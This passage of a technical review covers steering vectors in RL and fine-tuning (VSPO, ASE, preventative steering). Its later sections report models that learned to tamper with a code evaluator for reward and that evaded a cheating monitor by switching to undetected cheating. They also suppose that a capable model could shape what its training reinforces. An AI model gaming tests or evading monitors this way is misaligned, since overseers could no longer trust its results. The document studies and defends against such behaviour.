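γ measures how much useful contrast the steering creates. The upper bound on the number of updates needed is lower for VSPO than for reward-shaped GRPO if γ > min(λ, λ²/4) · Δ_min. Here Δ_min is the smallest gap in combined reward between the target and another answer, and λ is the range of x plus α times the range of y, divided by the largest such gap. Informally, positive steering has to favor the target answer over all the others by a wide enough margin, and that margin has to reflect the behavior.

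The second inequality is much stricter than this suggests. For the answer with the lowest behavior score, y(i\*) − y(i) is the whole range of y. Since δ_y can't exceed that range and the difference in ρ can't exceed 2, the inequality holds only if both are at their maximum. Positive steering must then produce only answers with the highest score, and negative steering only answers with the lowest. The unsteered policy is the average of the two, so exactly half of its answers must have the highest score. That could be true at one step, but not at the next, after training has made the target more common. The assumption therefore can't hold throughout a successful run unless all answers have the same behavior score. The analysis gives a plausible reason why contrast between rollouts helps, but the evidence for VSPO comes from its experiments.

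### What VSPO leaves in the weights

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps and tested it with the steering vector off. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the style of each answer from 0 (elementary) to 100 (expert) and instructed it to ignore correctness.

| Training | MMLU-Pro expertise | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MATH expertise | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 44.0% | 26.5 | 75.1% |
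| Reward-shaped GRPO | 30.6 | 63.5% | 27.0 | 75.2% |
| GRPO, style instruction while sampling | 30.5 | 59.2% | 39.8 | 75.3% |
| VSPO toward expert | 64.3 | 75.4% | 46.1 | 83.6% |
| VSPO toward elementary | 12.4 | 73.7% | 19.9 | 84.5% |

On MMLU-Pro, VSPO raised the expertise score by 38 points, compared with about 4 for reward shaping. The same model wrote the rewrites used to build the vector and judged the final answers, which might have biased the scores toward VSPO. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the VSPO model still scored 73.6, compared with 52.9 for a model trained by SFT on expert answers.

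In the last two rows, training toward expert explanations and training toward elementary ones led to accuracies within two points of each other on both benchmarks, which suggests that style has little effect on correctness. If so, rewarding correct answers alone would have done little to shift the style in either direction, and most of the change must come from the bonus.

The third row comes from a baseline that resembles VSPO but steers with words instead of a vector. The prompt includes an instruction to write for experts when the model samples answers, but not when the optimizer computes the update. This baseline didn't do as well as VSPO in either respect. However, it gives no bonus for style, while reward shaping gives a bonus but doesn't steer. VSPO does both, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes. Zhang and colleagues show that the vector steers more reliably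 than words. Asking Qwen3-4B for expert style could even make its answers more elementary than usual. The unsteered model also assigned much higher probability to vector-steered answers than to prompted or rewritten ones, which makes it safer to train on them as if they were the model's own.

Another experiment steered toward a behavior that is useful in itself, resisting misleading suggestions about the answer. With such a suggestion in the prompt, the original model was right only 23.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues built a vector from pairs of answers, one resisting the suggestion and one accepting it. VSPO raised accuracy to 64.2%, the highest of the methods they compared. Ordinary GRPO already rewards resisting the suggestion, because accepting it leads to a wrong answer, but many of its groups contained no correct answer to learn from. The simple model predicts that steered sampling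 will help most in cases like this, where the unsteered model rarely shows a useful behavior.

VSPO had a smaller advantage when the aim was shorter reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained with VSPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an average of 2,345 tokens, while one trained with a length penalty reached 59.1% with 2,617. The steering vector came from math questions, so at least some of its effect carried over to other subjects.

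### Does the model learn the vector itself?

The original expert-style vector kept working on later checkpoints, and expertise scores rose. VSPO therefore got stronger examples of the style from the same vector at the same strengths.

Supervised experiments suggest how a model could absorb a vector from steered answers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, steered a model while it wrote number sequences, then fine-tuned an unsteered copy on them. The copy's activations shifted in the same direction as the steered model's, even when the vector was random, but its behavior changed noticeably only if the vector already had a clear effect on behavior. In related experiments, a system prompt gave the first model a preference, such as a love of cats, and the copy picked it up from number sequences. Undoing the copy's shift along the learned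 direction removed more than half of the acquired preference.

So a model can learn something close to the vector, not just the wording of the answers. If that happens in VSPO, the weights of a later checkpoint would already produce a similar offset, and adding the vector would increase it, which would fit the rising scores. We could check this by comparing the vector with the change in the model's average activations.

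There are reasons to expect a weaker effect in RL, though. Blank and colleagues trained the copy to imitate all the answers, while RL lowers the probability of some of them. VSPO comes closest to their setting when every answer in a group is correct. The effect was also weaker and less consistent when they trained all the weights than with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights. Copying a preference from number sequences worked with adaptive optimizers such as Adam but not with plain gradient descent.

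### ASE: steering to find correct answers

Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, have no particular style in mind. (RLVR is RL with rewards that a program can check.) Their concern is that a model tends to try the same few approaches to a problem, so that eight rollouts may all fail in the same way. ASE steers the rollouts in different directions to get more variety:

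1. For each problem with both correct and incorrect answers, pair them at random. Run each answer back through the unsteered model and average its activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the incorrect answer's average from the correct one's.
3. Collect these differences over many problems, sort them into three clusters and average each cluster. This gives three directions.
4. Match each new direction to the most similar old one, blend the two equally and rescale the result to length one.
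5. For the next problems, sample two answers without steering and two along each direction.
6. Reward only correct answers, and update the unsteered model without a KL penalty.

ASE revises its directions as the model learns, whereas VSPO uses one direction that a developer chose. In an ASE run with a model that handles both images and text, successive versions of a direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 would mean no change.

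Zeng and colleagues tested on 954 problems whether steering the sampled answers produces useful variety before any further training. The model solved 54.1% of the problems at least once with eight unsteered answers per problem, and 56.5% with two unsteered answers and two steered along each direction. This small gain gives RL a correct answer to learn from on 23 more problems.

### Correcting for the steered distribution

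When one model writes an answer and the optimizer updates another, the answer is off-policy: the updated model might have been much less likely to write it. The standard remedy is an importance weight, which counts an answer less if the sampling method made it unusually likely. ASE applies one to each token:

w = min(c, probability without steering / probability with steering)

The cap c prevents a few tokens from dominating the update. Suppose steering raises the probability of the word "hence" from 4% to 40%. ASE then gives the word a weight of 0.1. VSPO's probability ratio leaves out the steered distribution, so the word keeps its full weight.

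In the simple model, an exact correction for whole answers would return the gradient from q(1 − q)(R_b − R_not-b) to its unsteered value, p(1 − p)(R_b − R_not-b), and so cancel, on average, the extra speed that steered sampling provides. ASE corrects only partially. It adjusts each token given the text before it, but doesn't adjust for steering's effect on that earlier text. A line of reasoning that the model found through steering can therefore still gain probability, while the words that steering made more likely receive less weight.

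A third approach can give a token extra weight when steering made it more likely. *Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) steers with a worked example in the prompt instead of a vector, and removes the example for the update. At most one of the eight rollouts for each problem uses the example. The method's ratio does include the steered distribution, dividing a token's probability without the example by its probability with it. The method then passes this ratio x through the function x/(x + 0.01). Because the function is steepest near zero, a token whose ratio is 0.1 affects the update about eight times as much as one whose probability the example didn't change. The same token would have a weight of 0.1 in ASE (if the cap is at least 1), 1 in VSPO and about 8 here.

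Huang and colleagues also use a steered answer only if it is correct. Its advantage is then never negative, so the update can reinforce a habit picked up from the worked examples even if that habit doesn't help. Discarding incorrect answers therefore acts somewhat like VSPO's bonus. ASE keeps incorrect answers, so a habit equally common in correct and incorrect steered answers is reinforced and discouraged roughly equally.

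### How much the direction matters in ASE

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math and tested it on six math benchmarks and three benchmarks covering other subjects. Each score is the average accuracy over eight answers per problem. As controls, they used random steering directions, directions computed after randomly swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and directions reversed to point from success toward failure.

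| Training | Math, steering off | Math, steering on | Other subjects, steering off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.74 | 18.86 | 18.02 |
| GRPO | 25.47 | 25.81 | 35.54 |
| ASE | 30.34 | 30.85 | 41.25 |
| ASE, random directions | 27.76 | – | 39.48 |
| ASE, shuffled labels | 27.56 | – | 39.93 |
| ASE, reversed directions | 27.87 | – | 39.13 |

With the steering vectors off, the ASE-trained model beat the GRPO-trained model by 4.87 points in math, so the gain is in the weights. Turning steering on at test time added only 0.51 points to the ASE model, about as little to the GRPO model, and even less to the untrained model. The vectors help mainly through the answers they elicit during training.

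Much of that value doesn't depend on what the directions encode. The three controls kept between 43% and 49% of ASE's gain over GRPO in math, and between 63% and 77% in other subjects. Reversed directions, which steer toward the activations of failed answers, helped about as much as random ones. They should have done harm if ASE worked by teaching the model to imitate the activations of successful answers. A likely explanation is that any moderate steering produces different answers, and the reward then selects the good ones. The real directions probably produce more good answers, which would account for the rest of the math gain.

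The effect of ASE may be small. Dr. GRPO, which uses no steering, scored 27.73 in math, the same as ASE with random directions. Adding ASE to Dr. GRPO raised its math score by only 1.34 points. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, ASE improved on GRPO by 1.87 points in math and hardly at all in other subjects.

Other methods also steer rollouts only to get more variety. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) describes adding random noise, rather than a steering direction, to the model's hidden states once, as the model processes the prompt, and evaluating without noise. In *Guided-RLVR* (2026), a small controller uses the model's hidden state to choose steering tokens and inserts them between sentences. RL trains the controller along with the model.

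VSPO and ASE have different effects because their rewards differ. VSPO's bonus favors the steered behavior on every prompt, so the model learns that behavior. In ASE, RL reinforces whatever led to correct answers, but the reward doesn't favor anything else the vector encoded. Using the expert-style vector in ASE should therefore improve math but not necessarily make explanations more expert. However, Zeng and colleagues measured mainly accuracy, so their results can't rule out that the model also picked up incidental habits from the steered answers.

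### Learning from a steered teacher without a reward

If the reward makes random directions useful, they should stop being useful without it. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this. The student model writes its own answers without steering. At every position, a frozen copy of the original model predicts the next token with a steering vector on, and the student learns to match those predictions. The vector depends partly on correctness, because it contrasts correct answers of limited length with all the others, but no reward selects among the student's answers.

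With the real vector, the average math accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 67.6% to 71.9%, while GRPO reached 70.8%. The student kept this gain without the vector at test time. But when Lu and colleagues used a random vector, scrambled the real vector's coordinates or reversed it, accuracy declined as training went on. In ASE, all the comparable changes still beat GRPO.

The two experiments use different models and training methods, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the results are what we would expect if a model trained to imitate a steered teacher takes on the vector's effects, good or bad, while RL on correct answers filters them. By the same reasoning, a badly chosen vector could do more damage in VSPO than in ASE, because VSPO's bonus weakens this filtering.

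### When the help stays in the prompt

VSPO and ASE both remove the steering before computing the update. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) examines RL methods that add a hint to the prompt, such as the first half of a solution, so that the model can learn from problems it would otherwise always fail. In these methods, the hint stays in the prompt when the optimizer computes the update. The model therefore learns how to answer when it has a hint, and that may not carry over to prompts without one.

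Le and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base became heavily dependent on the hints when trained with an existing method of this kind. They gave it eight attempts at each training problem, and the share it solved at least once fell by 27 percentage points without the hints. Their own method, ASH, mixes prompts with and without hints, which reduced the drop to 21 points. ASH also trains a steering vector alongside the model. Before each weight update, the optimizer adjusts the vector to make answers written with a hint more likely on the prompt without one. Adding the vector at test time recovered 11 of the 21 points.

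On new competition problems, the ASH model without its vector solved 35.7% within eight attempts, the same as a model trained with ordinary GRPO. With the vector, it solved 39.5%, so nearly all of this model's advantage over GRPO in competition math came from the vector rather than the weights. With ASE, the advantage was mostly in the weights, since turning the vectors on at test time made little difference.

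The work by Le and colleagues supports the idea that a model is more likely to learn to do without help if the update trains it on the prompt or activations it will have once the help is removed. This is the reason for computing the update without steering. However, they don't apply the vector while sampling, so their method isn't rollout-only steering.

### Whether the behavior would survive later RL

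VSPO shows that RL can move a steered behavior into the weights, but not that the behavior would stay there, because the bonus for expert style applies until training ends. Zhang and colleagues didn't continue training the finished model with a reward for correct answers alone, and the other studies of steered rollouts didn't follow a behavior through a second round of RL either.

The closest evidence comes from a baseline in which Zhang and colleagues taught a model expert style through SFT and then trained it with GRPO, which removed most of the style on MMLU-Pro. A style learned through VSPO might survive better because the model learned it from answers close to its own. The VSPO model also starts with higher accuracy, so later training has less to change.

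Here too, a KL penalty would help preserve the style if the reference policy were the VSPO model, and would work against it if the reference were the original Qwen3-4B.

The same kind of training should be less likely to overwrite ASE's gains, which are ways to reach correct answers. A later run that rewards correct answers on similar problems would tend to reinforce them.

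## When reward pays for the opposite of the steered behavior

In VSPO and ASE, the reward either favors the steered behavior or doesn't depend on it. Reward can also work against steering. For example, if graders preferred simple explanations, RL would push the expert-style model away from the style its vector supplies. In the closest experiment on such a conflict, a hook steers the model away from cheating on programming problems, while successful cheating gets the same reward as a correct solution.

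### A coding task that pays for cheating

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also alter the evaluator that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested this. An answer that fooled the evaluator earned the full 3.5.

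To find a direction for cheating, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair described pursuing a good score through an illegitimate shortcut, and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction d. It scored 97 at separating cheating rollouts from the rest, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57.

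The hook removes this direction in the middle-to-late layers while the model writes its rollouts. With d scaled to length one, the operation is

h′ = h − max(h · d, 0) · d

If the activation points toward "shortcut", the hook subtracts that part. Otherwise it does nothing.

After each model had trained for 200 steps, Wu and Tang measured how often it cheated on test problems when it could still alter the evaluator, and how many problems it solved when it couldn't.

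| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheats | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: cheats | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Hook on rollouts | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut score subtracted from reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Shortcut score multiplies reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
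| No access to the evaluator in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The hook lowered cheating by 27.6 points in Phi-4-mini and 25.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B, but both models still cheated on most problems. Models that had never been able to get reward by cheating almost never cheated. Relative to that baseline, RL overwrote most of the restraint the hook was supposed to provide.

### Why cheating came back

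Without any intervention, many rollouts altered the evaluator in roughly the first ten steps, but their answers still failed the altered version. The models then attempted the tasks honestly until about step 25. After that, they returned to cheating with a method that worked, and it came to dominate. Wu and Tang call this a rebound, and it appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

Their explanation is that honest work earned too little reward. In the simple model of one update, the change depends on the gap in average reward between honest work and cheating. If all code compiles and honest attempts succeed 15% of the time, about the rate Phi-4-mini reached after honest training, an honest attempt earns 0.95 on average. Failed cheating earns 0.5, so at first honest attempts earn 0.45 more. Once cheating works every time, it earns 3.5, which is 2.55 more than an honest attempt.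 If honest attempts succeeded 80% of the time, successful cheating would earn only 0.6 more.

Wu and Tang tested the explanation in two ways. They first used easier problems, on which Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never rebounded, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still rebounded. They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10 out of 256 rollouts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to cheating. The second test is more convincing because it changes the supply of honest reward without changing the problems.

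So the hook was working against a large, persistent difference in reward. The KL penalty could help very little because its coefficient was only 0.001.

### Did the weights route around the hook?

Wu and Tang say the hook was less effective because the model's parameters "remain free to route around the blocked direction". If so, RL bypassed the shortcut direction by finding a way to cheat that doesn't use it. This may be right, but Wu and Tang didn't trace another route, so the experiment shows only that suppression was incomplete.

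A simpler explanation is that some cheating got past the hook, earned the full reward and was reinforced. In the simple model, let the hook divide the odds of cheating by ten, whatever the weights have learned. If 5% of the unsteered model's answers would be successful cheats, about 0.5% of the steered rollouts are. The push toward cheating is then about nine times weaker at the start, but it still points toward cheating. Training with the hook therefore takes about seven and a half times as many updates as training without it before the weights alone would cheat half the time, but it does get there. (The result is the same whether or not the hook is on when the optimizer computes the update.)

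The rollouts would also understate the problem. When a fifth of the steered rollouts cheat, the same weights cheat 71% of the time without the hook. I chose the factor of ten for illustration, so the closeness to Phi-4-mini's 72.3% is a coincidence. But the example shows that a high rate of cheating after training can occur without a new route.

How to interpret the 72.3% cheating rate depends on whether the hook was on during the final test. Wu and Tang describe the hook as acting "during rollout generation" and never state whether they removed it for evaluation. If it was off, as that description suggests, the model cheated at that rate without any steering, and leakage could explain all of it. If it was on, the model cheated on most problems with the shortcut direction blocked, which is much closer to a bypass.

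Even then, we would need to know whether the hook had ever blocked cheating well. To find out, we would test a model that learned to cheat without the hook and one that learned to cheat despite it, each with the hook on and off.

| Explanation | Effect of the hook on the model trained without it | Effect of the hook on the model trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating leaked through | Large drop in cheating | Similar drop |
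| RL found a new route | Large drop in cheating | Little or no drop |
| The hook never blocked cheating well | Little or no drop | Little or no drop |

The comparison should use odds, because when a model cheats 99.9% of the time, its tendency to cheat can weaken a lot while the rate barely changes. Checkpoints saved midway through training would help for the same reason. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during RL, but a model can keep a direction intact and still cheat without using it.

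Part of this test has been done for another method. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes steering an updated model with a monitor prepared on its base version. On 64 problems, detected cheating fell to zero, and the model kept all twelve of its honest passes and gained two more. Cheating in the updated model evidently still depended on something that could be identified from the base model's activations. This result belongs in the table's middle column because it doesn't show what happens when steering opposes the reward throughout training.

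The hook may also have acted in the wrong place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* finds that steering on the prompt gives a better combination of low cheating and high accuracy than steering on the response. Swapping the prompt's activations between models could also transfer or reduce cheating. If cheating is already determined while the model processes the problem, a hook that acts only on response tokens acts after that point. The same swap could help locate a new route to cheating by showing whether, in the model trained under the hook, cheating now depends on activations at different positions or layers.

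A remedy from the same work adds a KL penalty on the model's predictions for the prompt's tokens but not for the response's. The penalty kept the cheating rate below 3% in three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. This suggests that constraining how a model interprets a task can limit cheating even when cheating is rewarded, at least when the constraint is applied in every weight update.

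### Changing what cheating earns

Wu and Tang's own remedy, Advantage Modification, uses the shortcut direction to change the reward and leaves the activations alone. Each rollout gets a score s, the projection of its activations onto d. The method standardizes the scores within each group and cuts the reward of rollouts that score above the group's average:

z = (s − group mean of s) / max(group standard deviation of s, 0.1)

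r′ = r · (1 − α · sigmoid(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

GRPO then computes advantages from r′ instead of r. The sigmoid turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the size of the penalty. An additive version uses r′ = r − α · max(z, 0).

At Wu and Tang's chosen setting, α = 2, what they call a discount reverses the sign of the reward whenever z is positive, because the sigmoid of z is then more than one half. The reward for a successful cheat with z = 1 falls from 3.5 to about −1.6. With α = 1, its reward would be 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for honest code that compiles but fails. This difference probably explains why Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell so sharply, from 84.0% to 24.9%, when α went from 1 to 2. The weaker result for the additive version fits this explanation, since that version leaves the same cheat with a reward of 1.5.

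Whether cheating still earns reward seems to matter more than whether a method acts on the training signal or only during generation, which is the distinction Wu and Tang draw. The additive version acts on the training signal but did only slightly better than the hook. The judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also acts on the training signal, through a penalty, and came close to the multiplicative version, though Wu and Tang group it with the hook as a method that works only at inference time.

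Wu and Tang say they compute the score from activations at the prompt's last token. But all rollouts in a group share the same prompt, so their scores would be identical, z would be zero and the penalty would never apply. The runs must have used something that differs between rollouts, presumably activations from the answers. A replication would first have to establish which activations were used.

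The multiplicative version also lowered the cheating rate on two newer models, from 79.0% to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B. Wu and Tang didn't test the hook on either model.

Putting the direction into the reward has its own risk, because RL can now increase the reward by changing the shortcut score instead of the behavior. Wu and Tang made the penalty one-sided so that very low scores would earn no bonus, but a cheating response that scores below the group's average still keeps its full reward of 3.5. It would be useful to know whether the cheating that remained after training had unusually low shortcut scores.

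This kind of evasion does happen with other monitors. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles that it could also pass by tampering with the problem or its tests. Their monitor could detect only one form of cheating. When they penalized flagged answers, the model completely stopped using that form and learned another that the monitor missed, which it used in about 26% of its answers.

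### Letting RL learn the behavior in a removable part

Ward and colleagues instead let the model collect the reward for cheating, but control which weights learn to cheat. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new neurons, called adapters, to every layer. Answers that the monitor flags update only the second adapter, while all other answers update both. The model also trains on separate coding problems with only the first adapter switched on. After training, the developer deletes the second adapter.

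Before the deletion, the model used the recognized form of cheating in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards it cheated in 1.6%, below the 4.7% it started with. It also solved 79% of puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible, up from 60%. Deletion alone doesn't explain the low cheating rate, because the model still cheated about 22% of the time when Ward and colleagues let every answer update both adapters and then deleted one.

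In this experiment, the model never developed the other forms of cheating, probably because it was already earning the reward through the first form and the others would have added little reward. Blocking the first form, with a penalty or a hook, removes that reward and makes every alternative more valuable.

Ward and colleagues consider another mechanism, absorption, for cases where unflagged cheating occurs. If the removable adapter already contains features for cheating, an update on an unflagged cheat may strengthen those features instead of building new ones in the adapter that stays. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak. In exploratory tests, update sizes didn't clearly distinguish the two adapters.

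If absorption were strong, a developer might need only a good starting point and no monitor. A blog post that Ward and colleagues cite tested this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a similar loophole. The first method used a steering vector to decide which answers should update the removable adapter. This seemed to work in an early setup, but a vector contrasting vampires with werewolves seemed to work too, because the cheating examples came from outside the model and almost any meaningful direction could distinguish them from the model's own writing. When the model produced all the answers itself, no vector built without labels sorted them precisely enough.

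In the next attempt, the author dropped the sorting and let every answer update both adapters. The author initialized the two adapters from the difference in activations between cheating and honest solutions, with opposite signs. The adapter that began nearer to cheating was supposed to learn the cheating. The model cheated at a rate of 0.529 with both adapters on and 0.195 with the cheating adapter reset to its initial state, a reduction of about 63%.

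I doubt that the direction explains much of the reduction in cheating. When the author reversed the signs, so that the reset should have applied to the wrong adapter, the remaining model still cheated at a rate of only 0.22. Evaluations used 32 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points at these rates if each prompt supplied one answer, so the two results are indistinguishable. Undoing either half of what RL learned may reduce cheating.

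The type of adapter may have made the test harder. Both adapters were LoRAs, which add their changes to the same weight matrix, and Ward and colleagues found that LoRA separated behaviors less well than extra neurons did. If each adapter could make any change to the matrix, every unsorted answer would give both adapters exactly the same gradient, so training on those answers would not widen any difference created by the initialization.

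### Steering with reward and against it

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, give a general argument about when an intervention during RL should last. Many motivations can produce the same rewarded actions. A model might solve a problem to help the user or to get a high score, and the reward is the same either way. Steering toward one of these motivations doesn't lower the model's reward, so RL creates no pressure to undo it. But if steering blocks high-reward actions, RL reinforces any way around it.

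They apply this to a proposal for keeping activations within a chosen region during training. They expect this method to be most useful for gently guiding RL toward one of several paths that work about equally well. If RL strongly favors leaving the region, it will eventually produce the rewarded outcome in a form that the developer's tools don't recognize.

The odds rule supports the first half of this, since a behavior that makes no difference to reward keeps its share at the optimum. So expert style should be fairly safe under a reward for correct answers and unsafe under a reward for simple wording. But a neutral behavior can still drift by chance, or decline because it happens to be less common in the answers that RL reinforces. Two paths also rarely get exactly the same reward, and with a weak KL penalty, even a small difference can decide which one dominates if training continues long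 enough.

Riché and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, which is that the model, like the developer, may be able to choose which motivations RL reinforces. A capable model that understood its training could give high-reward answers that express the motivations it already has, so that RL reinforces those. They call the evidence for their view suggestive, not decisive. For example, inoculation prompting fits their view because it changed how models generalized without stopping them from learning to cheat, but this result doesn't establish that motivation was the cause.

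Steering against reward can work if the developer also changes how the reward affects the model. Advantage Modification stops rewarding cheating, so reward and steering no longer conflict. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged but puts the rewarded behavior where the developer can delete it. Neither method makes a plain steering hook withstand an unchanged reward.

Wu and Tang come close to the needed comparison by running the same hook in both situations. Phi-4-mini trained with the hook cheated 72.3% of the time when cheating was rewarded, and 5.3% when it had no access to the evaluator in training. But the rate without access was only 2.5% without the hook, so there was little cheating for the steering to prevent. A better test would use a behavior that the model shows often and that doesn't affect the reward, such as expert style, then add a growing bonus for the opposite behavior and record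 when the model stops using the style.

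## Leaving the steering vector on while the weights learn

Steering a model only during training and then removing the vector can leave it with less of the behavior than it had before steering.

### A model with one number

Let b be the amount of a trait that the weights produce, and let the vector add a fixed amount α, so that the steered model's output is b + α. The original model has b = 0, and the training data call for an output of 1. Training minimizes

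loss = ½(b + α − 1)²

The gradient with respect to b is b + α − 1, and the optimizer moves b in the opposite direction. Without steering, the gradient starts at −1 and b rises to 1, so the model learns the trait. With α = 1.5, the output starts half a unit too high, so the gradient starts at +0.5 and b falls to −0.5. The steered output is then 1, which matches the data, but removing the vector leaves an output of −0.5.

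| Steering strength α | Gradient at the start | Trait left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The final value, 1 − α, doesn't depend on where b starts, so a model that already has the trait at b = 1 also ends at −0.5. That is useful for removing a trait, but a developer who steers toward expert style during training in order to keep it could end up with a model that uses it less than the original did.

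### Preventative steering

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering, which uses this effect to protect a model from bad training data. The vector comes from the model's answers under two kinds of system prompt, one asking for a trait such as malice and the other for its opposite. The developer adds the vector while fine-tuning on data that would teach the trait, then removes the vector after training.

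In these supervised experiments, the model learns to reproduce fixed answers, so the training data define a target, much as in the one-number model. RL has no such target unless the reward or the KL penalty creates one.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo et al., 2026) cites follow-up experiments that show why the method is attractive. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 new facts raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Steering against hallucination after training returned the hallucination score to its original level but lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Steering toward hallucination during training achieved the same reduction and left accuracy at 79%.

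Another of these experiments fine-tuned the model on its own answers, which gave it nothing new to learn. With the vector on during training, sycophancy and hallucination still fell from their original levels to about zero. The one-number model predicts this too, because b ends at −α when the target output is 0. The weights therefore compensate for the vector even when there is no bad data to protect against.

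### How steering reverses the gradient

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, examined this process inside the network. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers while adding an "evil" vector at one layer, at strength 1.5. They then turned the vector off and had a judge model score the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

They also calculated how the loss would change if the residual stream moved along the evil direction. Without steering, training favored more activation in that direction, and adding the vector reversed this. A random vector of the same length also produced pressure against itself, but the data hadn't been pushing the model in the random vector's direction, and it gave much less protection.

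When the evil vector was removed after training, the model's activations pointed less toward evil than the original model's did. Training without the vector made them point more toward evil. The loss behaved roughly as in the one-number model. At low strengths, the vector made the malicious answers easier to predict, and near the lowest loss, the gradient along the evil direction was close to zero. Stronger steering reversed the gradient and eventually raised the loss.

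Grant and colleagues tested whether the gradient's direction matters by altering the gradient during one pass through the malicious data. At every layer, they either forced its component along the evil vector to attenuate or amplify, or removed that component. The table gives the evil scores after training.

| Protection during training | Gradient unchanged | Forced to attenuate | Forced to amplify | Component removed |
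|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 9 | 94 | 78 |
| Evil vector | 8 | 1 | 85 | 10 |
| Inoculation prompt | 0.4 | 0.6 | 91 | 0.4 |

Without protection, forcing attenuation prevented most of the trait, and forcing amplification strengthened it. The same changes along a random direction left the score between 71 and 80. On ordinary data, forced amplification produced an evil score of 60, though the model's answers later became incoherent. The gradient along the trait direction can therefore control whether the model acquires the trait.

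Gradient reversal alone doesn't easily explain the results in the last column. Removing the component did nothing to protect an unsteered model, which evidently learned the trait through other directions. But the evil vector still protected the model when that component was missing. The score stayed at 10, when it should have risen to about 78 if gradient reversal were the only mechanism. Grant and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that a neutralized gradient can't explain inoculation prompting, and it seems to apply to preventative steering as well. Perhaps the vector also makes the malicious answers easier to produce, so the weights have less to learn in other directions.

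The test is imperfect because removing part of the gradient doesn't stop the activations from changing in that direction. Weight updates driven by other directions and other tokens can still change them.

The gradient's direction still helps predict how well a vector will protect against a trait. Grant and colleagues found that, before training, the evil vector opposed the gradient toward sycophancy, while a sycophancy vector didn't oppose the gradient toward evil. After training, the evil vector had given some protection against sycophancy, but the sycophancy vector had given little against evil, with a score of 81 compared with 91 without protection.

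### When the weights don't cancel the vector

The weights don't always compensate for the vector. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on reference answers while steering them from their usual answers toward those references, then removed the vector for testing. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 64.1% on grade-school math after this training, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.8% after fine-tuning with random steering vectors.

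Ordinary fine-tuning moved the activations along the vector, but training with the vector on moved them in a nearly perpendicular direction (cosine similarity of about −0.05). Chen, Vyas and colleagues also found that the trained adapter's projection onto the vector was about one millionth. They suggest that the vector supplied the style and format of the reference answers, which left the weights to learn what made those answers correct.

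In the one-number model, b stays at zero only if α equals the target. A real network has many other ways to reduce the loss, so training may leave the direction unchanged even when α doesn't equal the target. But a cosine of −0.05 may not be negligible, because the gradient similarities that predicted protection in Grant and colleagues' experiments were below 0.04.

Tang and colleagues found that steering during training only partly protected three Qwen and Llama models, even at a strength of 3. Without steering, fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers gave trait scores of 89% to 100%. With the vector on during training, scores were still 28% to 95%, depending on the model and trait. The original models had scored 4% to 34%, so they generally showed more of the trait after the vector was removed than they had before training. The one-number model predicts the direction of the effect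 better than its size.

### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector can overlap with directions that control other behaviors, so weights that compensate for the vector may change those behaviors too. Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering affects how models respond to harmful requests. General-knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs, and answers remained coherent, but refusal sometimes changed greatly.

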